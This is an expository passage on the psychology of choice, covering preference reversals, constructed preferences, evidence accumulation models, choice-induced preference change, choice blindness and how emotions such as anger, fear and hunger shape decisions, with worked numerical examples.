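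But not every difference between choosing and pricing comes from matching units. In a 1988 study, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one that would hold deaths to 500 a year for $55 million and another that would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the $55 million programme.

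Money might have counted for more in the second task because the answer was in dollars. Or people may look for a decisive reason when choosing ("this one saves more lives"), while filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* tested these explanations by also asking people how strongly they preferred one option. Although this is a judgement of degree, people favoured the option that was better on the most important feature about as much as they did when choosing, which supports the second explanation. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* suggests that the difference depends on the goal of the task. People give the most important feature more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal.

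People who own a mug usually demand more for it than other people think it is worth. Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested in 2007, attributes this gap to memory. According to the theory, people decide by silently asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why keep this mug?" and "why take the money?". Recalling answers to one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next, so people find more reasons for whichever side they consider first. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug, while people choosing between the same mug and cash start with reasons to take the cash. When the researchers made people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap between owners and choosers largely closed.

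Decision by sampling does without weights and reasons. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006 that people can't judge how good an amount is in itself. They can only compare it with other amounts that they remember or see in front of them, and count how often it wins:

subjective value of an amount = comparison amounts it beats / all comparison amounts

Suppose a woman looking at prizes of $4 and $16 happens to think of $1, $2, $3, $6, $9, $12, $15, $30, $50 and $100. The smaller prize is more than three of these ten amounts and the larger one is more than seven, so they are worth 0.3 and 0.7 to her. If she instead thinks of $1, $2, $3 and seven amounts above $20, both prizes are worth 0.3, and she has no reason to accept a lower chance of winning to try for the bigger one. Prices that people have just seen should therefore affect their choices between unrelated gambles.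 Christoph Ungemach, Stewart and Stian Reimers tested this in 2011 on shoppers leaving a supermarket, and found that the prices on their receipts helped predict which lottery they chose.

The three accounts overlap, but they differ on what would change a person's answer. If the response mode sets the weights, listing reasons in a different order should have no effect as long as the person still has to name a price. In query theory, the order is what changes the answer. If decision by sampling is right, a shopping receipt could change someone's preference even if the question and the order of reasons stayed the same.

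Each account also explains some facts badly. Weights that depend on the response mode can't explain decoys, because people are making a choice whether or not the third flat is included. Decision by sampling explains them easily, since the third flat gives the £900 flat a competitor that it beats on both rent and distance. But the simplest version of the theory has trouble with the original bets. A bigger prize should win more comparisons whether a person is choosing or pricing, but in the second experiment it raised prices and didn't change choices. This could be explained by assuming that the two tasks bring different amounts to mind, and one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did say that his view of the long shot changed when "it wasn't being compared with something". But unless someone can say beforehand which amounts will come to mind, this assumption can explain any result. An advantage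 of query theory is that researchers can ask people to write down their thoughts in order, though having to write down reasons may change how they decide.

### Is there a stable preference underneath?

Chater, one of the three people behind decision by sampling, draws the most radical conclusion. *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) argues that people have no hidden beliefs, motives or preferences to find. Instead, the mind improvises each answer when it is needed, and people mistakenly assume that the answer was there all along. Chater compares this with vision, in which we seem to see a whole room in sharp detail, but the eye takes in only a small patch at a time and supplies each detail when we look for it. He also points to choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made.

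One objection to Chater's view is that people are often very consistent, as they were in the easy cases of the kidney studies. He answers that each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, so habits build up much as precedents do in a court. This makes his view hard to distinguish from the view that people have stable preferences. If Nora's precedents lead her to eat lentils every day for twenty years, both views predict her lunch equally well. They differ over questions that are new to her. Chater has to say that there is no fact about how she ranks two options she has never considered, while his opponents can say that there is one and she hasn't found it yet. Sela and Simonson regard the constructive view as well established, but they also accept that some preferences are inherent and even heritable. This is awkward for Chater because genes come before any precedent. He could reply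 that genes affect how things taste or feel, and that people improvise from there.

Plott, whose 1979 experiments had failed to eliminate preference reversals, took the opposite view in 1996. His discovered-preference hypothesis holds that people do have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, people act impulsively at first, and they are still at that stage in experiments where they answer each question only once. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) provides some of the best evidence for this. In an auction with real money and repeated rounds, people's prices moved into line with their choices, and most of the one-sided pattern in their reversals disappeared.

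People who price a bet more consistently after several auctions may have discovered what it is worth to them, or they may have moved towards what others bid. In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids drifted towards the market prices they had just observed, which should not happen if each person is uncovering a private taste. That same year, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that asking people to consider an arbitrary payment for listening to an unpleasant noise affected all the prices they later asked for listening to such noises. People consistently asked for more money to hear longer noises, but the whole scale of their prices depended on the arbitrary first number. This suggests that people can price things consistently without having discovered what those things are worth to them, although a later replication found a much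 weaker effect.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggested a position between Chater's and Plott's, in which people construct preferences when a choice is unfamiliar, and those preferences become stable with experience. A parent buying a first pushchair doesn't know whether they want a heavy one for stability or a light one for convenience, but they do know after two years of lifting a heavy one.

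They tested this with a task nobody has practice with: earning points by listening to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness and length. After a warm-up, 84 students made 45 choices between noises and then rated every noise. Among students who had heard noises during the warm-up without choosing between them, 35% of the early choices contradicted the later ratings, compared with 21% of the last ones.

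This fits the idea that preferences settle, but the last choices came shortly before the ratings, so they would match the ratings better even if the students' preferences had kept changing at a steady rate throughout. Comparing early choices with early ratings, and late choices with late ratings, would have avoided the problem. The four warm-ups also made no significant difference to the total number of contradictions. The study gives stronger evidence that feeling certain was a poor guide to having a settled preference. Students whose warm-up choices had been easy, because one noise was plainly the better deal, later felt surer of their preferences than students who had practised on hard choices, but they were no more consistent.

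The casino customers are also a problem for this middle position, because they were used to gambling. Perhaps they had often chosen bets but had rarely, if ever, sold them. If so, experience makes a person's answers more stable only for the kind of question they have practised, and it may leave them with two settled habits that contradict each other.

### When a changed answer is a sensible one

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, dispute the assumption made so far that people who answer two equivalent questions differently have made a mistake. They agree that people construct many preferences, but argue that rationality doesn't require having a ranking ready for every pair of options. It requires people to construct their preferences sensibly, and a question often contains information that they would be foolish to ignore.

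A doctor's choice of words is an example. Speakers tend to describe a glass as half empty if it used to be full, and to mention a treatment's survival rate if that rate is higher than usual. A patient who hears "90% survive" can therefore reasonably guess that the treatment does better than the alternatives, and one who hears "10% die" can guess that it does worse. In the terms used for Nora's lunches, the patient's beliefs have changed but the weights have not. If the guess causes the framing effect, preventing the guess should shrink the effect. Leong and others tested this in 2017 with descriptions of how many shots a basketball player made or missed. They found that people's inferences about the average player were enough to produce the effect, and that blocking those inferences reduced it.

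Defaults work partly the same way. Countries that register everyone as an organ donor unless they object have far more donors than countries where people must sign up. In experiments, people took a donor default as a sign that policymakers thought donation was a good idea. This inference was right, because people who favoured donation were much more likely to choose a donor default when they imagined setting the policy.

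The list of options can be informative too. In one study, people set salaries for programmers in an invented language. One candidate had an average grade of 3.8 and had written 10 programs, and another had a grade of 3.1 and had written 70. People who saw both offered the second candidate more, while people who saw only one offered more to the first. Because the language doesn't exist, the other candidate was the only clue to whether 10 programs was a lot. Sher and McKenzie (2014) collected people's guesses about what was typical and gave them as background facts to new participants, each of whom saw a single candidate. The salaries they set showed the same reversal, so beliefs about what was typical were enough to cause it.

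This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every framing effect as proof of irrationality. It also gives some support to the view that preferences are stable, because changing beliefs would explain the results even if people's weights stayed the same. But blocking the inference in the basketball study did not remove the effect entirely, and McKenzie and colleagues claim only that some well-known biases work this way. The reply explains the bets least well, because Lichtenstein and Slovic told their students every probability and prize, so being asked for a price gave a student no obvious new information about the long shot.

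## How a decision forms, reverses and alters later preferences

People who construct a preference while choosing need time to do so. During that time they may lean one way, commit and then switch, and afterwards they may like the options more or less than before. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, mostly using much smaller decisions than giving up meat.

### How support builds up to a choice

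Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a running total. Suppose Nora stands at the canteen counter, choosing between sausage and lentils. Her total, x, starts at 0, rises when something favours sausage and falls when something favours lentils. She takes the sausage if x reaches +a and the lentils if it reaches −a. In each short slice of time dt, the total changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

The drift v is how strongly the evidence favours sausage on average, dW is a random jolt, and s sets the size of the jolts. Because of the jolts, x sometimes hits the lower threshold even though the drift points upwards. The chance that it reaches the upper one first is

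P(upper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

With v = 0.5, a = 1 and s = 1, this is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%.

The formula is the logistic choice rule again, with the drift doing the work of the difference in subjective value. But the model also predicts how long the choice takes:

average time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. With the same values, and time in seconds, Nora takes 0.92 seconds on average to decide. Someone with half the drift (v = 0.25) and thresholds twice as far away (a = 2) would also choose sausage 73% of the time, but would take 3.7 seconds. So response times can help to tell a hasty person with a strong preference from a careful person with a weak one when their choices look the same.

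If v stays the same, all the variation in Nora's choices is response noise. The decision ends once x reaches a threshold, so this simple form of the model can't account for a change of mind.

### Reversing a movement already under way

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, extended the model to cover people who switch after committing to a choice. Three people watched dots on a screen. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right, while the rest jumped about at random. Each person reported the direction by moving a handle to a target 20 cm away, on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand started moving, so nobody could gather more evidence on the way. Even so, the hand sometimes started towards one target and then curved round to the other.

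The researchers attribute these reversals to the time signals take to travel from the eye to the hand, about 300–400 milliseconds in this task. When a person committed to a direction, the dots shown in roughly the last third of a second had not yet influenced the choice. In the extended model, x keeps moving as this late evidence arrives. If x moves far enough back before the evidence runs out, the hand changes direction.

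The dots were partly random, so they favoured one side slightly more at some moments than at others. The fluctuations at the start of a trial tended to agree with the person's first choice, while those just before the movement were unrelated to it. When people switched, the late fluctuations favoured their final choice. This suggests that they were using new evidence, not just reconsidering what they had already seen.

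Most reversals corrected a mistake, and all three people's final choices were more accurate than their first movements. The model can explain this because the drift pulls x towards the right answer, which makes a wrong first choice more likely to be reversed than a right one. According to the fitted values, x had to travel back about 1.5 to 2 times the distance from the start to the threshold, and so past zero, to reverse a choice. If the figure is 1.75 and the other numbers are the same as Nora's, the hand is exp(2 × 0.5 × 1.75), or about 5.8, times as likely to turn back from a wrong first choice as from a right one. Right first choices are only 2.7 times as common as wrong ones, so corrections outnumber new mistakes by about two to one.

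How often people reverse a decision depends on the task. Resulaj and colleagues found reversals in a minority of trials, and fewer when two of the participants slowed down. In *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates*, people reversed 7.6% of hard decisions about moving dots and 1.3% of easy ones. Of the reversals in hard trials, 61% corrected an error. The patients in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* were under no time pressure and could still see the stimulus after they started to move. They changed their minds in about 10% of trials, and the model could predict the timing of these changes if it continued to accumulate evidence after the decision.

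Late signals can't explain every reversal, though. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, 11 people were told to respond only after the stimulus had gone, yet they still reversed 3% of their decisions. In most of those trials, the switch came more than 450 milliseconds after the stimulus disappeared, when any late signals should already have arrived. Resulaj and colleagues had themselves written that a change based on something retrieved from memory, or on new values, would need a more elaborate model than theirs.

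### Where the drift comes from

Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel applied an evidence accumulation model to food choices in 2010. They asked hungry people to rate snacks and then choose between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. People tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer. The model fitted best when a snack counted for about 30% of its subjective value while the person was looking at the other one.

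Suppose sausage is worth 5 to Nora and lentils are worth 4. While she looks at the sausage, the drift towards it is proportional to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. While she looks at the lentils, the drift towards them is proportional to 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. The average drift favours sausage if she divides her time equally, but it favours lentils if she looks at them for more than about 60% of the time, even though she values the sausage more.

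Armel, Beaumel and Rangel found in 2008 that people were somewhat more likely to choose an appealing snack if the experimenters showed it for longer. Looking therefore has at least some influence on choice, though people may also look longer at whatever they are already leaning towards.

The experimenter controls the drift in the dots task by choosing how many dots move together, but researchers have to take it from people's own ratings when the choice is between snacks. The model can explain how a rating turns into a choice and how long that takes, but not why Nora rates sausage at 5. The difficulty is greater when she chooses on moral grounds. A researcher could estimate v from her lunches, but v would then only summarise the lunches it was supposed to explain. If she came to care about pigs, v would change, and the model wouldn't predict when or why.

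The gaze model also keeps the subjective values of the two foods fixed while Nora decides. Experiments on harder choices suggest that these values change during the decision.

### Preferences shift towards the option that is winning

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to imagine they were looking for a job in marketing. The students first rated individual job features, such as working in a cubicle, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). They then chose between offers from two companies. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $800 more than the average and gave more holiday, but offered only a cubicle and had a 35-minute commute. The students rated the same features again immediately after choosing,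 and once more a week later.

The researchers combined each student's ratings into a score for how strongly the ratings favoured the job that student chose. The score averaged 0.41 before the students saw the offers, 0.95 when they chose and 0.10 a week later. For example, students who took Bonnie's Best found the cubicle more acceptable when they chose the job, but this did not last. The first ratings already leaned slightly towards the job students later chose, so deciding strengthened their preferences rather than reversing them.

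The students also rated how important each criterion was, from 0 to 8. The ratings for criteria that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.6 at the decision. A week later they had risen only to 4.8, although Simon and colleagues describe these shifts as returning close to where they began. Over the same week, the ratings for criteria in the chosen job's favour fell from 5.9 to 5.2, so the gap between the two shrank from 1.3 to 0.4.

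A second experiment, with 82 students, showed how fast the shifts can fade. The students chose one job from each of two pairs, then rated the features again 10 minutes after the second choice. By then, three of the four groups of choosers were back near their original ratings. The exception was the group that chose Bonnie's Best, whose score in its favour was 0.31 at the start and 1.19 after the delay. The researchers had no clear explanation for this.

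Part of the rise and fall may come from the wording of the questions. When students made their decision, they rated the cubicle "at Bonnie's Best" and may have had the good salary in mind. The earlier and later questions did not name a company. Simon and colleagues reply that this would be unlikely to shift the ratings of every feature in the predicted direction, and that other experiments less prone to this problem found similar shifts.

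An earlier experiment, reported in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, gives better evidence about the cause. People again chose between job offers. A single decisive advantage for one job was enough to make that job's other features look better and the rival job's features look worse. This suggests that leaning towards a job changes how people see its other features.

In the equation for dx, the drift would depend on x, just as x depends on the drift. A student who leans slightly towards Bonnie's Best begins to think a cubicle isn't so bad, and this makes them lean further. Such a process would help people decide confidently between nearly equal options. It would also matter most when the choice is hard, and *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports this pattern in choices between snacks. People's ratings of how nutritious the snacks were shifted along with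 their ratings of how pleasant they were. A snack's nutritional value does not depend on its taste, so making a choice can apparently change beliefs as well as preferences.

*The Elasticity of Preferences* (2016) followed people for longer, having them make the same kind of choice twice, 6 to 8 weeks apart. In between, their preferences returned close to their original levels, but then shifted again to support the second choice, whether or not it was the same as the first. Asking people what they want just as they decide will therefore exaggerate how much they prefer the chosen option. Simon and colleagues suggest that this temporary enthusiasm may be why some purchases end up unused in a cupboard.

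### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Older research looks at what happens after the choice. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp. He then let each student choose one of two items to keep, and asked them to rate everything again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen item and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists call this change the spreading of alternatives, and the procedure the free-choice paradigm.

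The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who has just turned down a good lamp can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good. Lee and Holyoak (2024) instead treat the spreading as the kind of shift seen in the job experiments, which would mean much of it happens before the person chooses.

For half a century, hardly anyone noticed that the procedure would show spreading even if choosing had no effect on preferences. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that this happens because a choice also reveals which item a person already liked better.

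Suppose everyone in a study likes one of two posters at 6 out of 10 and the other at 4, and nobody's liking ever changes. Each rating they give is one point too high or too low, with equal probability. The better-liked poster therefore gets a 5 or a 7, and the other gets a 3 or a 5. The researcher asks the people who rated both posters the same, which must be 5, to choose one. They all choose the poster they really like better. When they rate the posters again, the chosen one averages 6 and the rejected one averages 4. The average ratings have moved apart by 2 points, although nobody's liking has changed.

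A control group that rates the posters twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. The researcher can't tell which poster each of them would have taken, so the rises and falls cancel out and the average spread is zero. The choosers then seem to have changed by 2 points more than the control group.

The same reasoning undermines an experiment with four-year-olds. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom offered children a choice between two stickers, A and B, and then between the rejected one and a third, C. The children had rated all three equally. Of those who chose A over B, only 37% then chose B over C, as if rejecting B had made it less attractive. But each child may have had slight preferences that the ratings missed. If so, choosing A over B leaves three possible orders, A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, and B ranks above C in only one of them. About 33% of the children should therefore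 pick B even if their preferences stay the same.

Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group. They moved apart by 1.75 places in the second group, although these students had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the change. In a second study, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 among those who chose after it. Choosing itself might explain this difference of about one place, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

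Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that spreading must occur even if preferences don't change. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof was wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. But the experiments don't depend on the proof, and they are enough to show that ordinary free-choice results don't by themselves establish that choosing changes preferences.

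Researchers have since repeated the experiment in ways that avoid the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. Choosing still moved preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the analysis found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. Trying to persuade people to eat less meat had a much smaller average effect, 0.07, though diets are harder to change than ratings.

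The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. For *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran a large online experiment in which people made risky decisions with money at stake, and found no support for the effect. They had set out their plan beforehand, which makes the result harder to dismiss. Perhaps people have less room to find new merits in a gamble with stated odds than in a poster.

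The objection about revealed preferences also applies to the job experiments, because Simon and colleagues grouped students by the job they chose. But the objection can't easily explain why the shifts faded. In the poster example, the ratings would still average 6 and 4 a week later, because those are the true values. The students' ratings shifted back, so the decision must have done more than reveal what they had already wanted.

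These changes can last for years. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people rated holiday destinations, made imaginary choices between them and rated them again. Their ratings changed after the choices, and the change was still there 2.5 to 3 years later. This seems to contradict the job experiments, where most of the shift disappeared within minutes.

The difference may lie in what people rated. The students in the job experiments rated features, such as cubicles and commutes, that could belong to any job, and they had heard that both companies were moving away. The would-be travellers rated the destinations themselves. Someone who remembers choosing Greece over Thailand has a reason to rate Greece highly again, but people have little reason to remember that they once found a cubicle tolerable. This explanation would fit Chater's idea that people treat their past choices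 as precedents, but no experiment described here tests it directly.

### Defending a choice one never made

The best way to separate the effect of choosing from the preferences behind the choice is to convince people that they chose something they had rejected. If they then like it more, their original preference can't be the reason.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People caught at most about a quarter of these swaps, and otherwise explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally picked wasn't wearing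 any. The researchers named this effect "choice blindness".

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards pointed to a real failure to notice the swap, though some participants may have noticed and been too polite to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In a supermarket experiment by Hall and colleagues (2010), shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the two products were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

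The swaps also affected what people later preferred. When people chose between the same pairs of faces a second time, they were more likely to pick the faces they had first rejected, and rated them as more attractive (Johansson, 2013). The statistical problem with Brehm's method can't produce this result, because if the first choice revealed a true preference, people would reject the same face again.

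*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on political opinions, which one might expect to be more settled than preferences between two strangers' faces. In the experiment, 140 people in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, including a proposal that the state take over elementary schools from local councils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to oppose it.

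Participants corrected only half of the altered answers. They could change any answer by pressing a button, and the experimenter reminded them of this if they hesitated.

The researchers asked for the same opinions again a few minutes later and about a week later. Opinions had shifted towards the false answers and were still shifted after a week. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had to explain the answers than among those who only read them out and confirmed them. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, explaining the answers probably caused the larger shift. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

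These changes lasted longer than some others of the same kind. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which false feedback about choices between faces altered preferences at first but had no effect after a week. The political changes may have lasted because people who argue for a policy give themselves reasons they can recall later. Participants could also have repeated what they remembered telling the experimenter in order to appear consistent, though that becomes less likely as the days pass.

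In the second experiment, participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but those who were more involved in politics did not. This is some evidence against the objection that the trick worked only on people who had no opinion to begin with, like the respondents Converse described. But general political involvement is a crude guide to whether someone has a view on who should run schools, just as general political knowledge was a poor guide to which Americans held stable opinions. The researchers revealed the trick after the last survey, so the experiments can't show whether the new opinions would have lasted beyond the week.

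## What emotion does to a decision

The queasiness that put Nora off sausage after her ferry crossing was an incidental emotion, meaning it came from something unrelated to the decision. Guilt about the pig would have been an integral emotion, meaning one that the decision itself arouses.

People usually have more reason to heed an integral emotion, because it often reflects something they care about, but it can still mislead them. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of people who fear flying and drive instead, although driving the same distance is more dangerous.

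Suppose Nora is anxious and chooses a certain £8 over an even chance of £20. Her anxiety may have made £20 seem less worth having, or made an even chance feel like a poor one. It may have drawn her attention to the prospect of winning nothing. Or it may have made her think less carefully and take the simpler option. Any of these could explain her choice, so we can't tell from the choice alone how anxiety affected it.

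Lerner and colleagues reviewed about 35 years of research and concluded that emotions affect what people think about, how deeply they think and which goals they pursue. They also noted that the field had few competing theories and few definite conclusions.

### Does the body know first?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in the 1990s that people need feelings to decide well. According to his somatic-marker hypothesis, when an option turns out badly, the brain associates it with a bodily reaction, such as sweating. When the option comes up again, the reaction returns and steers the person away from it. The brain can also simulate the reaction without the body producing it, a process *Unconscious knowledge* calls the "as-if body loop".

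Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs, which come to this over the first ten cards:

| Deck | Win per card | Losses | Total after 8 cards | Total after 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
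| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250, on card 9 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250, on card 10 | +$400 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain, kept preferring A and B. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients did not. The Iowa researchers claimed that this response guided healthy players before they knew which decks were bad.

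Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that claim in 2004. They questioned players in more detail and found that those who favoured the good decks could usually say which decks were better. These players may have acted on what they knew. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) stopped players after every ten cards to ask what they knew, and recorded their sweating throughout. Players learned to choose well after they gained the relevant knowledge, but a difference in sweating between good and bad decks did not precede this learning.

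The payoffs also allow other explanations for these results. Deck B is far ahead after eight cards, so anyone who learns from experience should like it at first. The patients may therefore be slow to abandon a deck that used to pay, which is a different problem from lacking a bodily warning. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did as well as healthy people. The bad decks also have bigger wins and losses, so people may sweat because more is at stake. When Ingrid Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the bigger amounts in 2002, players sweated more before drawing from those decks.

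Defenders of the hypothesis reply that none of these objections refutes it and that other evidence, including brain scans and drug studies, supports it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that critics wrongly assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. That may be a fair reading of Damasio, but it gives up the most striking claim about the Iowa task, that the body warns people about a bad choice before they know it is bad. The as-if loop also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a player who shows no bodily reaction may have simulated one. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the body's role altogether. On Damasio's own account, the brain evaluates an outcome before the body reacts to it, so it is unclear why the brain should need that reaction to choose.

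### Anger and fear pull in different directions

Early research on incidental emotion sorted feelings into good and bad. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people cheerful or upsetting newspaper stories and then asked how many people die of various causes. Those who had read upsetting stories gave higher estimates, even for causes unrelated to the story.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2000 that sorting emotions into good and bad is too crude to predict how they affect judgement. Emotions come with appraisals, which are judgements about the situation. An angry person feels certain about what happened and believes someone was in control of it, while a frightened person feels uncertain and powerless. If these appraisals carry over to the next decision, angry people should see less risk than frightened people, though both feel bad. Lerner and Keltner found this pattern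 among people prone to anger or fear, and again when they induced the emotions in an experiment. Differences in felt certainty and control statistically accounted for the effect.

Lerner and colleagues tested how fear and anger affect judgements of risk in a national sample of Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some people read a news story about the threat of anthrax, chosen to frighten them, and others read about people celebrating the attacks, chosen to anger them. The frightened group saw more risk than the angry group, including on risks unrelated to terrorism. The anthrax story could have changed people's beliefs directly by giving them information about danger, but that explains the difference on unrelated risks less well.

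Specific emotions also seem to affect the gap between what owners demand for something and what others would pay. When Lerner's team first made people feel disgusted, owners asked for less and buyers offered less, and the gap disappeared. Sadness also lowered the prices owners asked, but it raised what buyers offered, so the gap reversed. The researchers' explanation is that disgusted people want to get rid of things and take nothing in, while sad people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by buying or selling. In later experiments, sad people accepted 13% to 34% less money than people in a neutral state to avoid waiting three months. Disgusted people were as patient as those in a neutral state, so feeling bad was not enough to make people impatient.

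An emotion can lose influence on a decision while the person still feels it. When angry people expected to have to justify their decisions to experts, their anger had less effect on the punishments they chose, although they were just as angry. But directly warning disgusted people about disgust did not stop them from giving up their possessions.

The theory makes it easy for researchers to find a goal that fits a result once they know the result, because someone who wants to change their circumstances might buy, sell, gamble or quit a job. Theories of mood have a similar problem. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes two that make opposite predictions about gambling. According to one, happy people avoid risks to protect their good mood, but according to the other, they take more risks because they notice encouraging signs.

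Experiments on regret, a related emotion, have not replicated well in recent attempts. In 1996, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people preferred a gamble if they were going to learn its outcome anyway, apparently because they wanted to avoid finding out that they should have taken it. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, failed to reproduce this or a second finding, that the possibility of regret affects how far people stick with a failing course of action. These failures don't refute Lerner and Keltner, because regret about an option is an integral emotion, but they make it risky to rely on any small experiment on emotion and choice that nobody has repeated.

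### Choosing for a self in another mood

People often have to make decisions for a future time when they will feel different. The economist George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that hunger, pain, fear and desire change what people want, and that people underestimate this effect when they are not in such a state.

In a 1998 study of office workers in Amsterdam, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested whether people's current state affects what they choose for later, using hunger rather than an emotion. The workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. Among those who would be hungry, 78% of the workers who were hungry when choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Among those who would be full, the figures were 42% and 26%. The workers took their future hunger into account, but their current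 hunger also affected their choice.

Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin later put the error into a formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, people predict their future feelings perfectly, and if it is 1, they assume they will always feel as they do now. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 to Nora when she is hungry and 3 when she is full. With α at 0.4, she predicts while hungry that its value to her after lunch will be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5, so she buys too many. Applying the formula directly to the snack percentages gives a crude estimate of α, which is (78 − 56)/(78 − 26), or 0.42, for full people predicting hunger, and (42 − 26)/(78 − 26), or 0.31, for hungry people predicting fullness.

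Part of this may be a reasonable inference, since someone hungry at four o'clock today has a reason to expect to be hungry at four next week. But the error also seems to extend to emotion. Leaf Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2012 that people overestimated how willing they would be to perform something embarrassing in public for money. People whom the researchers first made mildly afraid or angry overestimated it less, presumably because the emotion, though unrelated to the decision, resembled what they would feel while performing.

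Psychologists also disagree about whether people overestimate how strongly an event will make them feel. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of this error comes from a mismatch between the questions asked before and after the event. Beforehand, people think they are predicting their feelings about the event, but afterwards researchers ask how they feel in general. This objection applies less to Loewenstein's experiments because they compare choices.

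### Feeling and reasoning in moral judgement

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose ideas long dominated the psychology of morality, thought that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning. In 2001 Jonathan Haidt proposed a social intuitionist model, in which an intuition, often a sudden feeling, produces the judgement and the person then looks for reasons to defend it. He pointed to people who condemned consensual incest between adult siblings in a story that ruled out harm. An interviewer could therefore rebut their reasons, but many still condemned it and admitted that they couldn't say why. Haidt accepted that reasoning sometimes changes a judgement, but thought this happens mostly when one person's argument gives another person a new intuition.

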